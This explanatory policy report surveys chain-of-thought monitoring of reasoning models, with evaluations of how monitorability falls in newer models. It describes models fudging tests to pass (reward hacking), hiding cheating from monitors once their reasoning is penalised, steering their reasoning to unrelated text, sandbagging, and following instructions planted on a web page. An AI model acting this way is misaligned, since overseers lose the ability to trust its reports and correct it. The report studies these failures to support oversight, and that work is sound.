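# Policy options for overseeing advanced AI systems whose reasoning cannot be fully trusted

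## What it means to oversee a model through its reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text in which an AI model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Developers and researchers read it, mostly with the help of other AI models, to notice when a model is cheating on a task, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or about to do damage. It is one of the best tools they have for this, but it is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and finds that all three report new difficulties with their most powerful models. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

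Developers, outside evaluators and governments can try to keep this reasoning readable and honest, and can build oversight that does not depend on it. Knowing where the text comes from helps in judging either kind of measure.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Today's strongest AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Developers train a network by adjusting the strengths of its connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides this training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the result. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them,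 and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a chain of thought before its answer. The same assessment illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning system worked through the lines in turn, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Its chain of thought is not a clean proof, however, because it includes a remark just before the final choice that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well".

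*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek did such training with its first reasoning model, R1-Zero. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the submitted code on test cases, and gives a reward for a correct result and a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between prescribed markers. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 keep to the format, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the whole text of the right attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics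 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer, with more checking and backtracking.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the position paper that set the terms of this debate, starts from the fact that nobody scored the content of the model's reasoning during training. Training pushes a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless, whereas unscored reasoning only has to help produce a right answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training would have removed from the answer, such as an intent to cheat.

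This freedom left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed together. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. In a later stage, it also scored whole responses for harmlessness, including the reasoning. Even this early recipe therefore trained the reasoning directly, so R1's chains of thought may be polished.

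### A model that "fudges" a test

Developers often give reasoning models tools, such as a browser, a memory and a computer for running programs. A model with these tools is called an AI agent, and it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. Agents are commonly used for programming, where people check code with tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do.

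*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes an experiment in which a model working on a software task wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a test. It then changed the test so that the existing code passed, instead of making the code work. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking.

Without the chain of thought, a reviewer would see only an edit to a test file and a passing result. Programmers routinely edit tests for honest reasons, such as when a test is wrong or out of date, so the reviewer would have to study the code to tell cheating from maintenance. A single sentence in the chain of thought reveals the cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) claims more generally that monitoring chains of thought can be "far more effective" than monitoring actions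 and outputs alone.

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, so the monitor is usually another AI model. It reads the chain of thought along with other information about the interaction and flags anything that looks suspicious. Korbak and colleagues write that the system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action, or pass it on for closer review. In the coding case, a developer might discard the edit and have the model try again, or send the whole exchange to an engineer.

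Control is the ability to stop or correct an AI system once monitoring has revealed a problem. It needs its own mechanisms, such as a hold on the edit until the monitor has finished and an engineer with the authority to reverse it. A monitor that goes through the logs the next morning may find the fudged test after the product has shipped. Monitoring also helps only where it is switched on. In 2026, agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the activity had it been running, though this is the company's own judgement of its safeguard.

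Monitoring and control do not make a model well-behaved. A developer who catches every fudged test still has to train the model to stop fudging them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring, safety training, behavioural testing and code review as separate layers of defence. These layers can interfere with each other. If a developer penalises the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

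### The position paper of July 2025

The 41-author paper by Korbak and colleagues is unusual for bringing together researchers from competing companies. One lead author worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The other authors included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and researchers from Meta, Amazon, the evaluator METR and several research groups. Four further experts endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

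Its main argument is that a sufficiently long sequence of reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought. Nearly all frontier models use a network design called the transformer, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, information travels up through a fixed number of layers and never back down, so the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. To carry an intermediate result beyond that limit, the model must write it out as text, which enters again at the bottom layer when the model works on the next token. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person doing long division.

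Reading a model's reasoning helps with safety only if the worst behaviour requires long reasoning. The authors think it often does, because a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection to sabotage a project or copy its own weights out of the company. The text must also mean what it appears to mean. The authors argue that a human can follow it by default, because pre-training on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use language as people do, although a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code.

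The paper acknowledges that each of these steps could fail. A model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally, leaving a chain of thought that looks harmless. Some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning, and there will be more of these as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. The argument also covers only tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and fewer tasks will meet that condition as models improve.

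The other argument, from propensity, is that models tend to write out their intentions even when they don't need to. The paper quotes chains of thought that include "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and, from a model that had followed instructions planted on a web page, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The fudged test is probably another example, since changing a test is easy and a capable model could likely have done it without writing out its reasons. Future models may not write out their intentions as often.

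The authors say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far rests on necessity and how much on propensity. The difference matters because a propensity offers little protection against a model that has some reason to drop it. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) relied on a related observation, that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. That support has since weakened. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's ability to control its chain of thought was "substantially higher" than that of two earlier models. This removes an obstacle to suppressing information, although, as Davies and Bearman point out, having the ability does not mean that a model uses it.

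Ordinary development choices can also weaken both supports. RL that scores only results gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning close to readable English, and more of this training may make the reasoning drift further. Developers may also score the chain of thought directly for being short, polite or in one language, which rewards its appearance. Training the answer to look good can push the reasoning to look good too, because the same weights produce both. If a developer uses a monitor to find and repair the training tasks on which models cheat, the cheating that survives over many training runs may be the kind the monitor misses. New network designs could also permit latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation that never becomes text.

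The paper therefore recommends that developers build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards (the reports on capabilities and safety tests that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. A developer who sees monitorability fall during training might go back to an earlier version of the model, and one who adopts a design without readable reasoning should document the decision. The paper accepts that a small loss of monitorability might be acceptable if supervising the reasoning directly improved a model's conduct enough. It does not recommend showing chains of thought to the public, which would let users report problems but would also put companies under pressure to make the reasoning look safe. The paper recommends these measures in addition to other safety work, not as a replacement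 for it.

Six months later, the industry took up much of the programme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from a body representing frontier developers, adds two preferences to the call for evaluations. It prefers that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and favour designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. Both preferences hold only "all else equal", and the brief grants that other considerations may override them. Neither document names a level of monitorability below which a developer should hold a model back. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after reporting a decline in its monitorability is compatible with both documents.

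### What "cannot be fully trusted" covers

A model can do its reasoning internally and write down little or none of it. OpenAI says the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

A model's reasoning can be unreadable. The forum post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* gives "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of the phrases that reasoning models may come to use. In its report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning. Researchers call reasoning legible when a human can easily follow it. Legibility has not declined uniformly across models. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as still legible, though harder to monitor than that of past models.

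A model's reasoning can be readable without reflecting the computation that produced its answer. The model may reach an answer first and write a plausible justification afterwards, or writing may help the computation while the words describe something else. Faithfulness is the technical term for the match between the text and the computation.

Finally, a model may shape its reasoning for the reader, rewording or omitting parts because a monitor is watching or because training has rewarded presentable reasoning. This is the worst case for oversight because the record would be least reliable where the model had something to hide.

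A chain of thought with some of these defects is still worth reading. The sentence about fudging the test was useful even though nobody had shown that it fully described what the network was doing. A stated plan to cheat is good reason to step in, but a clean chain of thought is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially on tasks the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. Even a chain of thought with none of these defects is no help if the monitor misses what is in it, which is why Davies and Bearman include the monitor's performance among their conditions for the method to work.

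### Who can act, and when

Developers have the earliest and most numerous chances to affect whether a model can be overseen through its reasoning. They choose the network design before training starts, decide what to reward during training, install monitors when their own staff begin to use the model, and decide whether and how to release it. Each choice may carry a burden, and Delaney and colleagues call the overall burden on a developer of keeping reasoning monitorable the "monitorability tax". They see a coordination problem because everyone might gain if all developers accepted this burden, but each may fear being overtaken by a rival that does not.

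Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims before release, after release, or while work is under way inside the company, if the company gives them access. For a pilot assessment in early 2026, METR obtained internal models and their raw chains of thought from the participating developers. In a closer arrangement, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

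Governments can reach every developer in their jurisdiction at once, which no company or evaluator can. They can set requirements for training and release, make monitorability a condition of public purchases, and negotiate with other states so that foreign competitors bear the same burden. Enforcing any of this requires ways to verify compliance, which Delaney and colleagues advise governments to build before any rule exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about the systems that AI companies use only internally, so governments would start at a disadvantage.

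## How far written reasoning can be trusted

Davies and Bearman list five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. The model has to write out its reasoning, and has to need the writing for complex work. A person has to be able to read the text. The text has to reflect the computation that led to the answer. A monitor that reads it has to catch harmful behaviour, and catch more than it would by watching the model's actions alone. The order matters, because even an excellent monitor can't find a plan to cheat in an empty chain of thought. They don't claim that the list is complete, but every failure they found in the research literature violates at least one condition.

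### Whether the model needs to write

One way to test the first condition is to stop the model from writing any reasoning and see what it can still do. The UK AI Security Institute did this to GPT-6 Astra with competition mathematics. It measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's estimate of Astra's horizon without written reasoning as 30.9 minutes, almost nine times the 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

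Mathematics problems are a convenient measure, but nobody knows how well the results carry over to planning to steal data or sabotage a project. Still, many of the things a developer wants to catch, such as fudging a test, take less thought than a half-hour competition problem, so Astra probably writes out its reasoning about them from habit rather than need.

OpenAI found that Astra also writes less reasoning than Sol at ordinary settings. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability mostly to these short, uninformative texts. This finding applies to ordinary use, whereas the institute's test may look artificial because OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off. Necessity and propensity, the two grounds for monitoring written reasoning that Korbak and colleagues described in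 2025, are therefore both somewhat weaker in Astra.

A chain of thought can also give false reassurance. A model with latent reasoning might keep producing the text while relying on it less and less. Davies and Bearman write that nobody has confirmed such a design in a frontier model. They would let qualified outsiders see both the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture, since the raw reasoning alone can't establish that the model needs it.

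Outside evaluators had uneven access to models' reasoning in 2026. The AI Security Institute could read Astra's raw reasoning. For its own cyber evaluations, it plans to monitor the reasoning summaries that users receive through OpenAI's API, but it found up to 80% of these summaries missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

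### Whether a person can follow the text

Legibility is the easiest of the five conditions to check, because anyone who reads the text can see when it is hard to follow. To measure it, Davies and Bearman propose a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Researchers first calibrate a language model against human ratings, then use it to rate chains of thought from tasks that the tested model solved. The rater judges only whether a person who knows the language could follow the reasoning without outside help. It does not assess whether the reasoning is correct or honest, so made-up reasoning that is easy to follow would score 4.

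Google DeepMind reports legibility for Gemini 4 Argon in a similar form and describes the reasoning as "free of spontaneous obfuscation". OpenAI and Anthropic use their own definitions, so the three companies cannot be ranked.

The most useful evidence on Astra comes from the AI Security Institute, whose testers could generally understand its raw reasoning. However, Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and uses more unclear phrases. The institute expects that some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as the names of the levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules. The institute tested single exchanges, but preliminary evidence suggests that the reasoning gets harder to read in the later steps of a long task. That would be unfortunate, because agents do most of their work in long tasks.

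Grammatical reasoning can also make a model's actions sound more innocent than they are. In a set of tests called Impossible Coding Tasks, OpenAI found that Sol tended to describe its workarounds as ways of bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described them as normal code modularisation, which means splitting a program into separate parts. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate hiding. Either way, a monitor may miss the cheating. In the earlier example of the fudged test, the word "fudge" revealed the cheating. If the model had written that it would "bring the test into line with current behaviour", the same edit could have attracted much less attention.

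### Whether the text reflects the computation

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in several ways, and each calls for a different test.

Researchers use hints to catch justifications that a model wrote after settling on its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a medical question in nearly every attempt. The testers then add a line in which the patient says he thinks the answer is D, and the model starts answering D. Since nothing else in the question changed, the patient's opinion must have caused the shift. If the chain of thought gives medical reasons for D without mentioning that opinion, it has left out the real cause. The test works only on questions where the hint changes the answer, and a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other things.

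The best-known finding from this line of work is the title of a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the exact rates they reported are out of date. The method is still used, and OpenAI credits the paper as one inspiration for its own tests with hints.

OpenAI found the same fault in Astra. In a set of health questions named for a patient's opinion, the added material shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about what influenced its answers than Sol's did, even when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the added material more often than Sol's.

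Researchers test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and letting the model continue. They might cut the reasoning off halfway or change an intermediate result from 56 to 54. If the model relies on the text, the wrong number should lead to a wrong answer. If the answer stays right, the model probably did not rely on the text, although a capable model might have spotted the error and corrected it without saying so.

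Researchers use paraphrase tests to look for steganography, a private code in the choice or order of ordinary words. They reword the model's chain of thought, keeping its apparent meaning, and have the model finish the task from the new version. If the model succeeds as often as before, it was relying on the meaning, while a lower success rate shows that the exact wording also mattered. The paraphrase has to be careful, because losing a detail that any reader would need could also lower the rate.

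OpenAI has seen no sign of such a code in Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is the most reassuring of its findings on monitorability, but it is less reassuring now that the institute's mathematics result has shown a large increase in the range of tasks that need little written reasoning.

None of these tests can replace the others, so Davies and Bearman want developers to run all of them before and after post-training. None of the three leading developers reports the full set. Anthropic's automated behaviour audits include a score for unfaithful thinking and consistently find some, although its internal evaluations show less of it in its more powerful models.

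Researchers disagree about how much a failed test should count. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues against treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of how it reached its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) concludes from an evaluation of 18 frontier models that models' explanations of themselves help to predict what they do.

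A model's explanation can leave out much of how it reached an answer and still help predict what it will do. Similarly, a driver's account of why he turned left may omit nearly everything that happened in his brain and still be a good guide to where he'll turn tomorrow. Such an account is inadequate for understanding the mechanism, but it can help foresee trouble if it improves predictions, and Mayne and colleagues have evidence that models' explanations do. Their result concerns models' explanations in general, however, and past accuracy would be least helpful for a model with a reason to mislead.

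Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. If a model works through a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its chain of thought is, strictly speaking, unfaithful, because the model used a fact that it didn't write down. But a monitor that knows the fact can still follow the working. A monitor therefore doesn't need complete faithfulness, and Guan and colleagues add that complete faithfulness is hard or perhaps impossible to measure.

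This standard applies to only one property at a time, and somebody has to think of that property first. A monitor may correctly judge whether a model cheated even though the chain of thought omits something else that nobody asked about.

### Whether the monitor catches harm

OpenAI published its main attempt to measure monitorability in December 2025, under the title *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite has 13 evaluations spread over 24 environments, and OpenAI groups them into three types:

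- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask about something that the testers can verify separately, such as whether the model hacked its reward on a coding task.

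The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which equals the square of their geometric mean. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone.

In an invented example, an agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. The monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that decided by coin flip would score 0.25, and one that flagged every run would score 0 because it would clear none of the honest ones.

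A monitor with a good score can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose the same monitor reads 10,000 runs, of which only 10 involve cheating. It catches 8 of them but also flags 999 honest runs. Its score is still 0.72, but engineers would have to look through 1,007 alerts to find the 8 cases of cheating.

A model sometimes gives the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. For example, a model might pick the hinted answer, D, in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint (20%) and in 24 of 30 with it (80%). About 6 of those 24 answers would have been D anyway, so the hint accounts for roughly 18 of them, or 75%. The score for intervention evaluations takes this ratio into account.

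With only 30 attempts on each side, chance alone can produce an apparent effect. A hint that does nothing will still appear to raise the rate on about half of all questions. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, meaning larger than 1.96 times its standard error, and compute the score from the other 40%. At the rates in the example, 18 attempts on each side give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the effect of 60 points is well above the threshold of 26.

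The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. In its original paper, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so the monitor was being marked down for not finding intent behind ordinary mistakes. Under the new rule, too few questions qualify after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score.

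In December 2025, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Two large training runs showed no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning. Some results were worse, including very low scores on a test of whether monitors can spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

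OpenAI ran the suite on Astra with the corrected method, so the error in the sandbagging result can't explain its findings. With Sol as the monitor, OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer. It largely closes in three environments and persists in two, the health questions with a patient's opinion and a test of destructive actions. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

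The narrowing gap suggests that Astra's longer chains of thought are nearly as informative as Sol's, but a monitor has to work with the reasoning the model actually writes, even when it is short. One possible remedy, from OpenAI's earlier research, is to ask the model afterwards whether it did "something sketchy" and read its reasoning about that question. This improved monitorability most when the original reasoning was short. The new chain of thought was more revealing than the model's reply. OpenAI called these results preliminary, and they come from models much older than Astra.

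Anthropic and Google DeepMind also test whether monitors catch harmful behaviour, but Davies and Bearman found no standard benchmark and configuration for comparing the companies. Davies and Bearman also point out that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text. It may be too weak, collude with the model it watches, or accept a biased rationalisation that the model wrote without intending to mislead.

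### Whether reading adds anything to watching

Monitoring uplift is the gain in detection when a monitor sees the chain of thought as well as the actions. To measure it, testers run the same monitor on the same cases with and without the reasoning, then subtract the second score from the first. The figures below are invented, and the monitor clears 90 of 100 honest runs in every row.

| Model | What the monitor sees | Cheating runs caught, of 100 | Score | Uplift |
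|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Actions only | 50 | 0.45 | |
| Older | Actions and reasoning | 80 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Newer | Actions only | 60 | 0.54 | |
| Newer | Actions and reasoning | 70 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The uplift falls by two thirds here, partly because the newer model's actions reveal more and partly because its reasoning adds less. Only the first change would be welcome, so the uplift means little without the scores used to calculate it.

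Astra's results moved in the same directions. OpenAI reports that a monitor with the full record does worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, while a monitor that sees only actions does better. Access to the reasoning still helps monitors substantially on average. Some of the improvement in the action-only score is real, because Astra more often discloses in its final answers what influenced them. But in one environment, Astra scored better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation, and OpenAI says Astra's intent to hide was no lower.

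How much a developer loses when uplift shrinks depends on the kind of harm. Deleting a database is evidence of misbehaviour by itself, and OpenAI expects a monitor to flag many highly destructive actions without any help from the reasoning. Sandbagging may be impossible to identify from actions alone, because a poor result in a safety experiment looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to. The chain of thought is most valuable in these cases, so an average over all kinds of misbehaviour is a poor guide to how much uplift a developer can safely lose.

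OpenAI's 2025 work found that monitors' performance improved faster with more thinking time if they could read the chain of thought. A developer whose monitor sees only actions would therefore gain less from spending more on it.

### Control over the reasoning

All these measurements assume that the model isn't shaping its reasoning for the reader. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability measures whether it could. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

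Across 13 reasoning models, the scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during training. It was reasonable to hope that developers' existing training methods would keep control low.

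By contrast, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in only 1.7% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, while Astra complied in 60.9%. The company restricted the length because longer reasoning is harder to control, and this restriction means the figures are not directly comparable with the range from March. The increase held across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction. In the AI Security Institute's separate test, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, and control again weakened as the reasoning got longer.

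In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol both discussed the odd instruction and then the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and still gave the right answer.

Astra evidently didn't need its chain of thought for that question, so it could write anything there. OpenAI finds more generally that controllability has risen along with what Astra can do without reasoning. The company is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training.

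Deceiving a monitor takes more than controllability. In these tests, the model follows a user's request, such as to use lowercase letters, and misleads nobody. To deceive, it would also need an aim to hide, would have to use its control for that purpose, and would have to finish the task without the reasoning it had suppressed. Davies and Bearman call controllability a likely prerequisite for actively undermining faithfulness. But a model with little control may still be hard to monitor, for instance because its developer trained the reasoning directly to look good.

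In March, a developer could argue that a model probably couldn't hide its reasoning even if it tried. For Astra, the developer has to argue that the model won't try, which is much harder to show. OpenAI found that Astra's monitorability fell further in adversarial tests.

The other two developers report smaller changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". However, Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning only slightly better than the earlier Mythos Preview, and Anthropic measured the increase with the prompt that worked best.

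After adjusting for length, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Greater control is therefore unlikely to explain why Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and a developer that tracked only controllability would have missed the problem.

Forecasts for chain-of-thought monitoring are mostly pessimistic. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year it very likely won't be adequate for what developers currently use it for. OpenAI is slightly more guarded. If future models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it thinks it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour with its current monitoring systems. It is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability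 in later training runs, but says it doesn't know whether these efforts will succeed.

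## Training good conduct without punishing thoughts

Developers now try to correct what a model does and leave alone what it writes while reasoning, a rule based on an experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. The researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used a second language model to monitor it. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict on the reasoning part of the reward, so that the model lost points for writing about cheating, the model wrote about cheating less often but continued to cheat.

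*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes smaller versions of this experiment. In one, a model writes short Python programs and earns a reward if they pass two tests it can see. A third, hidden test checks whether the program works in general. For example, if the visible tests require an output of 4 for an input of 2, and 10 for 5, a correct program doubles its input, while a cheating program looks up the two expected answers. In another version, the model solves hard mathematics problems, and the scoring program accepts any negative number as correct. When the reward also depended on a monitor finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning, the model learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and then cheat in its answer.

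A model can conceal its cheating almost completely. For *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. The model cheated in 86.3% of its runs. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating runs and 2.9% of the others, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that the model hadn't cheated. The researchers picked this version of the model because it concealed its cheating so well, so the result shows how bad concealment can get rather than what usually happens.

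### One fudged test under four policies

The fudged test described earlier shows why punishing the thought works so badly. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task. In 4 it repairs the code. In 6 it changes the test and says in its chain of thought that it is fudging. In 2 it changes the test but describes this as routine maintenance, and in the last 4 it fails. The table gives each attempt's advantage, a score used in DeepSeek's method. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

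| Policy | Honest repair (4) | Fudge, stated (6) | Fudge, unstated (2) | Failure (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: reward every pass | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Penalise the act | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalise the thought | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

If a developer does nothing, training rewards a fudge as much as a repair. Fudges are twice as common as repairs, so the cheating will probably spread, possibly beyond programming. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learn to hack their rewards can become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated this finding in a simple open-source training environment, averaging results over four or five training runs per condition.

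Penalising the act gives the best results in the table, but the developer has to recognise a cheat without help from the reasoning. Hidden tests can catch cheats, and the developer can also prevent the model from editing test files. *Shallow Beliefs* found that training in environments without the loophole reduced misalignment. Finding cheats by reading the reasoning and then deducting points for the act is a shortcut that will tempt many developers, but it amounts to the bottom row of the table, because the model loses points only for cheats it states in its reasoning. Removing flagged attempts from the training data has a milder version of the same effect, since unstated cheats still earn reward.

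When the developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, a cheat the model doesn't mention earns the same reward as an honest fix. The model at first admitted to three quarters of its cheating, and training now removes those admissions and reinforces the cheating it doesn't admit to.

The fourth policy is to teach the model why the act is wrong. It has no row in the table because it changes what the model attempts before anything is scored. A model that understands why people write tests might repair the code in 12 of 16 attempts, so even a crude scoring rule would mostly reinforce honest work.

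The rule against grading reasoning means that whatever assigns the reward in reinforcement learning has no access to the chain of thought. The rule excludes rewards for length and style as well as penalties for talk of cheating. Even a penalty unrelated to safety can make reasoning slightly less complete and readable. When Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty for long reasoning, its average score for these qualities on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 steps.

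### Teaching a model the reasons

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about written rules. The model first answers difficult requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, so that its chain of thought refers to them. Developers keep the answers that follow the rules, delete the rules from the prompts and train on what remains, which teaches the model to recall the rules unaided. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the grader sees the rules and the answer but not the chain of thought.

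*PRISM* (2025), a paper that proposes a different approach to alignment, credits deliberative alignment with fewer needless refusals and more resistance to adversarial prompts. It also notes that gaps or ambiguities in the rules can lead the model to wrong or narrow conclusions, and that someone has to keep the rules up to date. The method also makes monitoring harder. It doesn't punish bad thoughts, but it gives the model good ones to imitate, so a chain of thought that cites the right rule is weaker evidence of good intentions than if the model had arrived at the rule unprompted.

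In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that training models with deliberative alignment made covert actions rarer. These are actions in which a model secretly works against what its developer or user wants. But the models could sometimes tell that they were being tested, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from this. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

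Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, provides the best evidence on teaching such a document to a model. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had behaved badly. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

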